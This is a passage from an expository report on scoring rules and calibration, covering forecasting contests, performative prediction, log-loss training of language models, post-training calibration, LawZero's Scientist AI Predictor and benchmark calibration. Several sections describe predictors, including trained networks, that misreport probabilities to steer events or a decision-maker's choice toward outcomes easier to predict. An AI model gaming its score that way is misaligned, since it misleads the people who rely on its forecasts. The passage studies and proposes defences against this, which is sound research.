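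The probability that the better forecaster wins the competition approaches 1 slowly as questions are added. In the previous section's example, where the true probability is 0.5 and the forecasters say 0.5 and 0.6, comparing Brier scores needed about 400 questions to pick the better forecaster reliably. With lotteries, the better forecaster wins each one with probability 0.505, and the same calculation gives about 40,000 questions. An organiser with only a few hundred questions therefore has to choose between a strict incentive for honest reports and a reliable choice of winner.

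The lottery also can't use the logarithmic rule, because logarithmic scores are unbounded and can push a forecaster's calculated chance of winning outside the range from 0 to 1. Witkowski and colleagues show that changing the formula would not help, because under mild conditions no strictly honest contest can always give the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score a better chance of winning.

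### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen found other distortions on the public forecasting platforms of 2021, several in seemingly harmless details. Good Judgment Open and some related sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, then multiplied it by the share of that time she had an active forecast. If a question closed early because the event had happened, the remaining days did not count.

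Consider an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it does not happen by then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster says $p$ for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. Her expected penalty is

$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

If the question resolves "yes" early, those two weeks determine her whole score, but if it resolves "no", they are only two of the 52 weeks averaged. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting $p = 0.74$, although she believes the probability is 0.10. Weighting each day by the question's planned length, even if it closes early, fixes this. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw, and that the private platform its best forecasters used had a proper rule.

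Proper rules can also influence which questions people answer. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 will, on average, worsen it by answering any question whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if she knows that probability exactly. If a platform adds up scores relative to the crowd instead of averaging them, she gains by copying the crowd's forecast on every question. If prizes depend on rank, she gains by withholding what she knows. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers had to require comments from participants, and one leading forecaster admitted to commenting less because sharing was not rewarded.

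To address these problems, Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving forecasters the crowd's forecast on questions they skip, rewarding groups for their joint accuracy, and awarding prizes by lottery. They acknowledge that lotteries do less to correct the incentives of forecasters who mainly want the prestige of a high rank, unless the organisers also keep the winners anonymous.

### Forecasts that change the event

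Some forecasts affect their own accuracy. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes it with a function $f$. If the forecaster reports $p$, she believes that the event will then have probability $f(p)$. Her report is accurate if $f(p) = p$, in which case $p$ is called a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if $f$ is continuous. There is exactly one if, for some constant $c < 1$, changing the report by any amount $d$ changes the event's probability by at most $cd$.

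For example, suppose that

$$f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p$$

The only fixed point is a report of 0.60, which gives the event a probability of 0.60. The table shows the forecaster's expected logarithmic score for this and other reports.

| Report | Probability of the event after the report | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.560 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | −0.673 |
| 0.73 | 0.652 | −0.661 |
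| 0.80 | 0.680 | −0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.720 | −0.721 |

Her expected score is highest when she reports about 0.73, even though the true probability is then only about 0.65. Splitting the expected score into entropy and KL divergence, as before, shows why. Raising the report from 0.60 to 0.73 makes the event more predictable, which adds 0.027 to her score. It also makes the report higher than the true probability, which subtracts 0.015, so she still gains about 0.012.

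The convex curve $G$ from the proof of propriety gives the size of the error. When the forecaster reports $p$, her expected score is the height at $f(p)$ of the tangent drawn at $p$:

$$G(p) + \big(f(p)-p\big)\,G'(p)$$

The slope of this expression is

$$f'(p)\,G'(p) + \big(f(p)-p\big)\,G''(p)$$

The first term is new and comes from her influence on the event. At a fixed point the second term is zero, so the slope is zero only if $f'(p)$ or $G'(p)$ is zero. For the logarithmic rule, this happens only if a small change in the report doesn't affect the event's probability or the fixed point is 0.5. At any other fixed point, a small move away from honesty in one direction improves the expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of outcomes. If $f$ is drawn at random from a smooth distribution that meets mild conditions, the probability is zero that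 any fixed point strictly between the extremes is also the best report.

Setting the slope to zero gives the error in the best report:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

The error is therefore small if the forecaster has little influence, or if the curve bends sharply compared with its slope. With more than two outcomes, the equation becomes an upper bound. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities is at most the sensitivity of $f$ times the steepness of $G$, divided by the smallest curvature of $G$. If the sensitivity never exceeds some $L$ below 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most that bound divided by $1-L$. In the worked case, the error is 0.079 and $L$ is 0.4. Dividing 0.079 by 0.6 gives about 0.131, which is the distance between the best report of 0.731 and the fixed point of 0.60.

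On yes-or-no questions, the logarithmic rule limits the error more tightly than the Brier score does. The ratio $G'/G''$ is $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the logarithmic rule, which never exceeds 0.224, and $p - 0.5$ for the Brier score, which can reach 0.5. In the worked case, the best report under the Brier score is 0.80, even further from 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score, using five outcomes and about 950 randomly generated linear functions. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The forecaster's influence in these simulations was arbitrary, so this result shows that substantial errors are possible but doesn't establish how large they would be in practice.

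### Changing the scoring rule

If the error depends on $G'/G''$, one remedy is to choose a curve that keeps this ratio small everywhere. For two outcomes, an exponential slope, $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$, makes the ratio $1/K$ at every report. With $K = 40$, the error in the worked case is 0.01 and the best report is 0.617. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence.

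The drawback is that such a rule penalizes mistakes unevenly. With $K = 40$, it penalizes a small mistake near two thirds almost 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. A person would have little reason to be careful about probabilities where the penalty is small, and a trained model might learn them poorly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any rule with an equally strong guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence.

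Even a rule that rewarded only fixed points could favor some of them over others. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of a bank run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest report has an expected logarithmic score of −0.325 at 0.1 or 0.9, and −0.673 at 0.6. A forecaster who limited herself to accurate reports would therefore avoid 0.6 and be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, although depositors would certainly care which she chose.

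In the main model of *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), the event's probability drifts part of the way from its starting value towards the forecast. The worked case fits this model, with a starting probability of 0.60 and a drift of 40%. Chan adds audits, which impose an expected fine that grows with the distance between the forecaster's report and the starting probability. Under the Brier score, an expected fine equal to the square of that distance lowers her best report from 0.80 to 0.63. Chan proves that, under a proper rule, a fine of any size leaves some incentive to misreport unless the starting probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. He therefore replaces the score with a flat fee minus the fine, so the forecaster can only lose by departing from the starting probability.

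This assumes that an auditor is more likely to catch larger misreports, which requires some knowledge of the probability that the client wanted to learn. Chan concedes this, and also that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. His rule has another problem in his second model, where confident forecasts push the event's probability back towards 0.5, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the probability starts at 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, it falls to 0.64. Chan's rule still rewards her for reporting 0.9, even though publishing that forecast makes it wrong.

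### Several predictors in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives each of several predictors its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If one predictor makes the event easier to predict, the others benefit just as much, so the gain cancels.

Suppose the worked case has two predictors, and the event responds to the average of their reports. If both report 0.60, each scores zero. If one reports 0.73 instead, the event's probability rises to 0.626. That is closer to the other predictor's report than to 0.73, and the predictor that reported 0.73 has an expected score of −0.024.

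Hudson's main results concern decisions. Suppose a person must choose between two actions, the first with a 0.5 probability of a good outcome and the second with a 0.25 probability. A predictor forecasts the result of each and receives a logarithmic score for the action the person takes. If both forecasts are honest, the person takes the first action and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. If the predictor lowers its forecast for the first action to 0.2 and stays honest about the second, the person takes the second action. The predictor's expected score rises to −0.562, because the second action's outcome is easier to predict.

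Hudson proves that when two or more predictors receive zero-sum scores, the person takes the best action in every equilibrium and all predictors give honest forecasts for that action. The person must follow a suitable decision rule, such as judging each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. Predictors have no strict incentive to be accurate about actions not taken, unless the person sometimes chooses at random. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee the best action and honest forecasts for it.

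The proofs make the demanding assumption that all predictors know the true probabilities. They also require a sufficiently detailed list of actions. For example, if someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what they order there. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the training process reward predictions for their effect on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. This was a toy problem, but the networks in one version made differing predictions. That gives some hope that the method tolerates disagreement.

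### Training that gives no credit for influence

The last remedy keeps the ordinary scoring rule but changes how the predictor learns. After each report $p$, the trainer treats the resulting probability as fixed and works out which report would have scored best against it. Under a strictly proper rule, that report is $f(p)$, and it becomes the next report. The predictor gets no credit for having changed the event's probability. In the worked case, a predictor that starts at 0.90 moves to 0.72, then 0.648, then 0.619, and approaches 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the process settles, it settles on a fixed point, and that related methods that update gradually converge under suitable conditions. They also find that prices in prediction markets end up close to a fixed point if each trader is small.

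The result is accurate but not necessarily desirable. In the bank-run example, a predictor that starts just below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 ends at 0.9. The process neither favours nor prevents the outcome that is worse for depositors. An older proposal avoids this problem by asking for predictions about a hypothetical world that the prediction cannot influence. The Scientist AI design, which the next section describes, also aims for a predictor that gains nothing from its effect on the world.

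All such training assumes that the predictor learns to ignore its influence. Hudson lists ways this could fail even when the training calculation leaves influence out. A model might learn to search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models that score best, and so select for influence without intending to. A model trained only on historical data, where it could not have affected anything, might behave differently once people act on its forecasts.

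## Logarithmic loss in training language models on text

A language model is a program that forecasts how a text continues. It gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and forecasts again. The forecasts come from a neural network with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a huge collection of existing text and adjust the weights to improve its forecasts. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions.

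### Scoring each token

Pretraining applies the logarithmic rule to each next token in turn. Suppose a page begins "Snow fell overnight", and each word is one token.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of the page) | Snow | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| Snow | fell | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Snow fell | overnight | 0.2 | −1.609 |

Because logarithmic scores add up, the total of −4.605 is also the score of the whole phrase, to which the model gave a probability of 0.01. The average log loss is 1.535 per token. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity, which here is 4.64. A model that spread its probability evenly over 4.64 tokens at every step would get the same score. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens the same way. If another model split "overnight" into two tokens and gave the phrase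 the same probability of 0.01, its perplexity would be 3.16.

The network produces a number $z_j$ for each token, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the model can't raise its score by giving every token a high probability. If token $i$ comes next, the slope of the score with respect to $z_j$ is $o_j - p_j$, where $o_j$ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the rest. Now suppose token $j$ follows a certain kind of passage in a fraction $q_j$ of cases. On average, training pushes $z_j$ in proportion to

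$$q_j - p_j$$

If a model gives a token a probability of 0.9 but the token follows only 70% of the time, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit is 0.2, so training lowers the logit. The average gradient is zero when the probability matches the frequency.

### Faithful to text, not to truth

The frequency in that formula is how often people wrote the token. Suppose 80% of writers who discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon falsely say that it is. A model that gives the false claim a probability of 0.8 has an expected score of −0.500 on the deciding word, while one that gives the true claim 0.99 has an expected score of −3.686. The logarithmic rule rewards an honest forecast of the text, which in this case gives the false claim a higher probability than the true one.

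This is also true of more capable models, because a model that can work out the truth still scores best by forecasting what the author wrote. That forecast depends on the preceding text. If the passage comes from an astronomy textbook, the model should give the false version a much lower probability, because a textbook author is less likely to write it. In an exam with an answer key, the letter printed after the question is usually the correct one, so a good forecast of the text is also a good forecast of the truth.

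### When a lower loss brings calibration

Gibbs' inequality implies that the best possible forecaster reports the true frequencies, but no real model is that good. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.9 with some other number, would lower its expected loss.

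Changing a miscalibrated model's forecasts to match the observed frequencies always lowers its log loss. For example, if events forecast at 0.9 happen 70% of the time, changing 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.154 per forecast. If every forecast already matches its frequency, no such change can lower the loss, because the scoring rule is proper. A model can therefore be calibrated while its loss is far from the minimum, as Brier's constant forecast of 0.3 was.

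Training may still miss such a gain if the model cannot represent it. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. Half the cases are "no" and half are "yes", spread evenly over positions from −3 to 1 and from −1 to 3 respectively. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of "yes" is 0.5, but the S-shaped curve has to climb steadily, and the one with the lowest log loss gives about 0.79 at position 0.9. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but minimising log loss does not produce it, even though log loss is proper.

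A large neural network can represent many more relabellings, though not every abrupt one. For the squared loss, the researchers therefore consider only gradual relabellings, in which the adjustment changes no faster than the forecast. They call the largest reduction in loss from such a relabelling the post-processing gap, and prove that the gap is always at least the square of a smooth version of calibration error. If the gap is 0.0001, for example, that error is at most 0.01. They prove a corresponding result for log loss.

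The claim that well-trained networks leave almost no gap is a heuristic, and the gap has to be small on new data. Earlier image classifiers memorised small training sets, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low loss on new images, and many of these classifiers were poorly calibrated. Language models are trained on so much text that their training loss and their loss on new text are nearly the same.

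### Calibration before post-training

Early evidence fits this account. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave the letters matched how often those letters were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

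Open-ended questions have no lettered options, so a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of one wording is not the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

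Pretrained models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all of these tests, including models with under a billion weights, though nobody had trained them to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the relabelling argument. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives that answer 70% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by making that answer less likely on those questions. To do so, it must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, roughly how its answers will divide.

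The explanation predicts that a model will be miscalibrated when it reasons step by step, because its answer isn't determined until the end. Pretrained models that reasoned this way on the mathematics problems were indeed miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. On one set of problems, the most common answer was almost always right even though it was only slightly more common than the others.

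### What post-training changes

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. If an answer earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model's expected reward follows the linear rule from the start of the report. The model does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right, so how often it gives an answer no longer indicates that answer's probability of being right. Human ratings, a less direct reward than correctness, aren't a proper score of the model's probabilities either.

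Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a temperature adjustment. The adjustment divides every $z_j$ by the same constant, the temperature, which moves the probabilities closer together if it is above 1. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is the usual reference for the damage post-training does to calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that this happens even when accuracy improves, and adds that common benchmarks make the problem worse by rewarding guesses.

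Newer measurements show the same loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which marks text as coming from a user or from the assistant.

| Model (billions of weights) | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained in chat format | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained without chat format | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
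|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. The smaller Gemma model had an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 0.421, which is about what it would get if it were certain of every answer. Brier scores also got worse for every model, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the overconfidence.

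Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the post-trained models how likely a given answer was to be correct, presenting it either as the model's own or as the user's. The models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Labelling the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining.

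The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the kind of post-training and on how calibration is measured. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version post-trained only to imitate example answers, using log loss, was better calibrated than the one that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning on many measures in older, mostly small models, but on one of its datasets every model was well calibrated by at least one measure. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording the question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its pretrained version.

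All these comparisons need both versions of a model, so they cover open-weight models, most of them released between 2023 and 2025. They don't measure how much calibration the strongest models of 2026 lose in post-training.

### Scientist AI

Pretraining thus rewards honest forecasts of what text comes next rather than of what is true, and post-training mostly removes the reward for honest forecasting. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a different target in its Scientist AI design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

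If a web page asserts X, the training set records "source S asserted X", with the author, place and date, which is true even when X is false. The training set includes plain factual statements only for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone ran, and proven results. The Predictor must then explain the records, and its possible explanations for an assertion of X must include "X is true". Such statements are latent, meaning that the data never directly show whether they are true.

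The Great Wall example shows what this could achieve. Suppose 95% of authors would assert visibility if it were true, and 80% would repeat it if it were false. Of ten independent authors, eight assert it and two deny it. The ratio of the probabilities of this evidence under the two hypotheses is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.20}\right)^{2} = 0.247$$

With even prior odds, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 0.20 for visibility, while the best next-token forecast gives 0.80 for the assertion. The calculation depends on how readily people repeat this falsehood. The Predictor would have to learn that from sources' records and from measurements.

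The training objective must be zero when the Predictor's answers equal the Bayesian posterior and positive otherwise. The posterior is a broad initial set of beliefs conditioned on all the data. Bengio and colleagues don't commit to a formula. The KL divergence from the posterior, averaged over all queries, would meet the condition, but computing the posterior exactly is generally impossible.

Developers must also never reward, rank or select a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Each training run uses a fixed dataset. If an answer affects later events, developers may add those events to a larger dataset for a later run, but may not use them to choose between versions of the model. The Predictor is allowed to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. If several forecasts would each prove accurate once published, separate software chooses between them by criteria that people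 can audit.

### The formal claims and what they rest on

Several of the claims are proved. One is that the posterior is indifferent between futures that the initial beliefs treat as interchangeable. Another is that confident errors, in which the Predictor is nearly certain but the posterior isn't, become rare. If the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on almost all queries, the share of queries with such errors approaches zero. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since each such error requires a sizeable gap between the Predictor's answer and the posterior.

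The main safety theorem concerns accidents of training. A guardrail, which uses the Predictor's own estimates, withholds any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers behind this guardrail would still raise those odds beyond a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem groups Predictors by their training loss and states that, at every step of training,

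$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

The bound's usefulness depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$, which nobody can yet compute. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, but if it reached $1/R_{\text{shell}}$, the bound would allow a probability of 1. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error had an independent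 chance of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network uses the same weights for every query, so one error in what it learned about harm could produce thousands of these wrong approvals together. This seems to be the weakest point of the argument, and it needs to be tested experimentally.

The argument for accuracy assumes that the true causal model is among those the Predictor can consider, that the data are informative enough to identify it, and that statements about the world explain the records better than statements about what people claim. Developers would also need a reliable way to convert raw text into attributed records. The paper gives requirements for this conversion but no finished algorithm.

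Bengio and colleagues treat it as an empirical premise that the factual style of statement keeps its meaning even in politics and history, where almost every record is an assertion. They argue that the required "X is true" explanations give the model practice in every field, and that one fact can explain many people's claims at once. They accept that they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model's answers reflect what it has internally represented. A network could hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations. The guarantees are also relative to the posterior, so they don't cover hazards that the data don't reveal, deliberate misuse, or agents that other people build around the Predictor.

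### Do current models' probabilities fit together?

A Scientist AI Predictor could answer a question directly, or it could consider possible explanations $z$ and average over them. Its two answers should agree, because of the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether current models already satisfy this law without special training. In one item, three invented sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and their track records suggest how careful each one is. The model has to judge whether one of the sources, a gazette, is careful. The correct probability of that is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

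$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Other items involved machine faults, or claims that combine several facts about invented people and companies. Some items included every number, and others used only words such as "usually". Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. Potash also worded some items in three ways, to distinguish unstable answers from a gap that remains under every wording.

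| Model | Average gap, 90 items | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 | 4,400 |
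| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were consistent to within 2 percentage points on average. All seven models had gaps of at most 0.055 on the fault and source items that stated every number. The gaps were largest for combined claims described in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's persisted. GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, which repeated sampling would reduce. The persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item, so a fixed correction would not remove them.

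Consistency alone is a weak requirement. A model that answered 0.5 to every question in the gazette item would satisfy the law exactly while giving no information about the answers. In these tests, though, a large gap was a useful warning of error. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less, partly because two answers that disagree widely cannot both be near the truth.

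Longer reasoning on the same item did not make a model more consistent. Averaging over explanations did not reliably improve accuracy either, since the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The estimates of persistent gaps come from 57 items, and the models ran at different reasoning settings, so the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain.

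## Measuring calibration and grading answers in AI benchmarks

A forecaster who knows a fair amount but is overconfident can have the same average log loss, such as 0.639, as one who knows less but reports that uncertainty accurately. An evaluator can distinguish them by splitting the average into three parts.

### Splitting the log loss

Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the forecasts, the forecaster stated $p_k$ for each of them, and a fraction $f_k$ of its events happened. The earlier split of the expected score into entropy and KL divergence applies within each group, so the group's average log loss is

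$$H(f_k) + D(f_k\,\|\,p_k)$$

Now suppose the forecaster had stated the base rate $\bar f$, the fraction of all the events that happened, every time. Her average log loss would have been $H(\bar f)$, and the same split gives

$$H(\bar f) = \sum_k w_k\big[H(f_k) + D(f_k\,\|\,\bar f)\big]$$

Using this equation to replace the average of the $H(f_k)$ terms, we get

$$\text{average log loss} = H(\bar f) \;-\; \sum_k w_k\,D(f_k\,\|\,\bar f) \;+\; \sum_k w_k\,D(f_k\,\|\,p_k)$$

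The first term is the uncertainty, which depends only on the events. The second is the resolution, which is large when the forecaster sorts the events into groups with very different frequencies. The third is the miscalibration, the penalty for assigning probability $p_k$ to events that happen at the rate $f_k$.

Suppose a forecaster states 0.8 for 50 events, of which 70% happen, and 0.2 for another 50, of which 30% happen. Half of all the events happen, so the uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693. In both groups the frequency is 0.2 away from the base rate, which gives a resolution of 0.082, and 0.1 away from the stated probability, which gives a miscalibration of 0.028. Her average log loss is therefore

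$$0.693 - 0.082 + 0.028 = 0.639$$

The next table compares her with three others who forecast the same events. The first two sort the events into the same two groups as she does.

| Stated probabilities | Resolution | Miscalibration | Average log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.639 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.935 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
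| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who states 0.95 and 0.05 has a worse log loss than the one who always states 0.5, although her forecasts contain more information. Replacing her 0.95 with 0.7 and her 0.05 with 0.3 would remove all of the miscalibration, but no such replacement can help the forecaster who always states 0.5.

The same split works for other proper scoring rules because each has its own entropy and divergence, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22.

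### Why ECE is a poor target

Like Brier's constant forecast of 0.3, the constant forecast of 0.5 has a perfect ECE, so by this measure it ranks above the informative forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 and ties with the best forecasts in the table. A developer who trained or selected models for low ECE alone would have no reason to prefer a model that gives higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

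The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.62 to each of 50 events, of which 72% happen, and 0.68 to each of another 50, of which 58% happen. If one group covers everything from 0.6 to 0.7, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. If the evaluator splits that group at 0.65, the ECE is 0.10.

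Very small groups cause the opposite problem by making a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If she states 0.5 for fair coin tosses, the observed frequency in groups of ten will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average by chance, so her ECE will be about 0.12.

A proper score avoids these problems because the evaluator can compute it for each forecast without grouping, and because a forecaster who throws away information gets a worse expected score. But it combines two kinds of failure in one number. A forecaster who states 0.663 and 0.337, and whose events happen at exactly those rates, has the same average log loss, 0.639, as the forecaster who states 0.8 and 0.2. The first needs better evidence about the events, whereas the second only needs to change the probabilities she states. It therefore makes sense to report the proper score together with its parts, although the parts,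 unlike the total, again depend on the grouping.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read the probability that a model gives to each letter. These probabilities are a full forecast over the options, so the logarithmic rule applies directly, and every model is forecasting the same thing, which is the letter in the answer key. But commercial services often withhold the probabilities this method needs. The method also works better for models that answer immediately than for models that reason first, because by the end of the reasoning nearly all the probability is usually on one letter.

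The alternative is verbalised confidence, in which the model writes a probability along with its answer. This works for open-ended questions and for any model that produces text. However, the event being predicted is now "my answer is correct", which differs for each model. A model that gets 4.4% of answers right and always states 4.4% has an average log loss of 0.180. One that gets 46.4% right and always states 46.4% has a log loss of 0.691. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the much weaker model scores better because its failures are more predictable. Log loss or Brier scores for verbalised confidence therefore mean little unless the evaluator also reports accuracy.

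### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice, which the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety created with nearly 1,000 experts. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale prompts each model for a final answer and an estimate of its confidence, and uses another model, o3-mini, to compare the answer with the key. Scale reports accuracy and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, this error is based on the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, but it is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more.

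The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from Scale's leaderboard as of 1 May 2026. The last column below, added for reference, shows the approximate calibration error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
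| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
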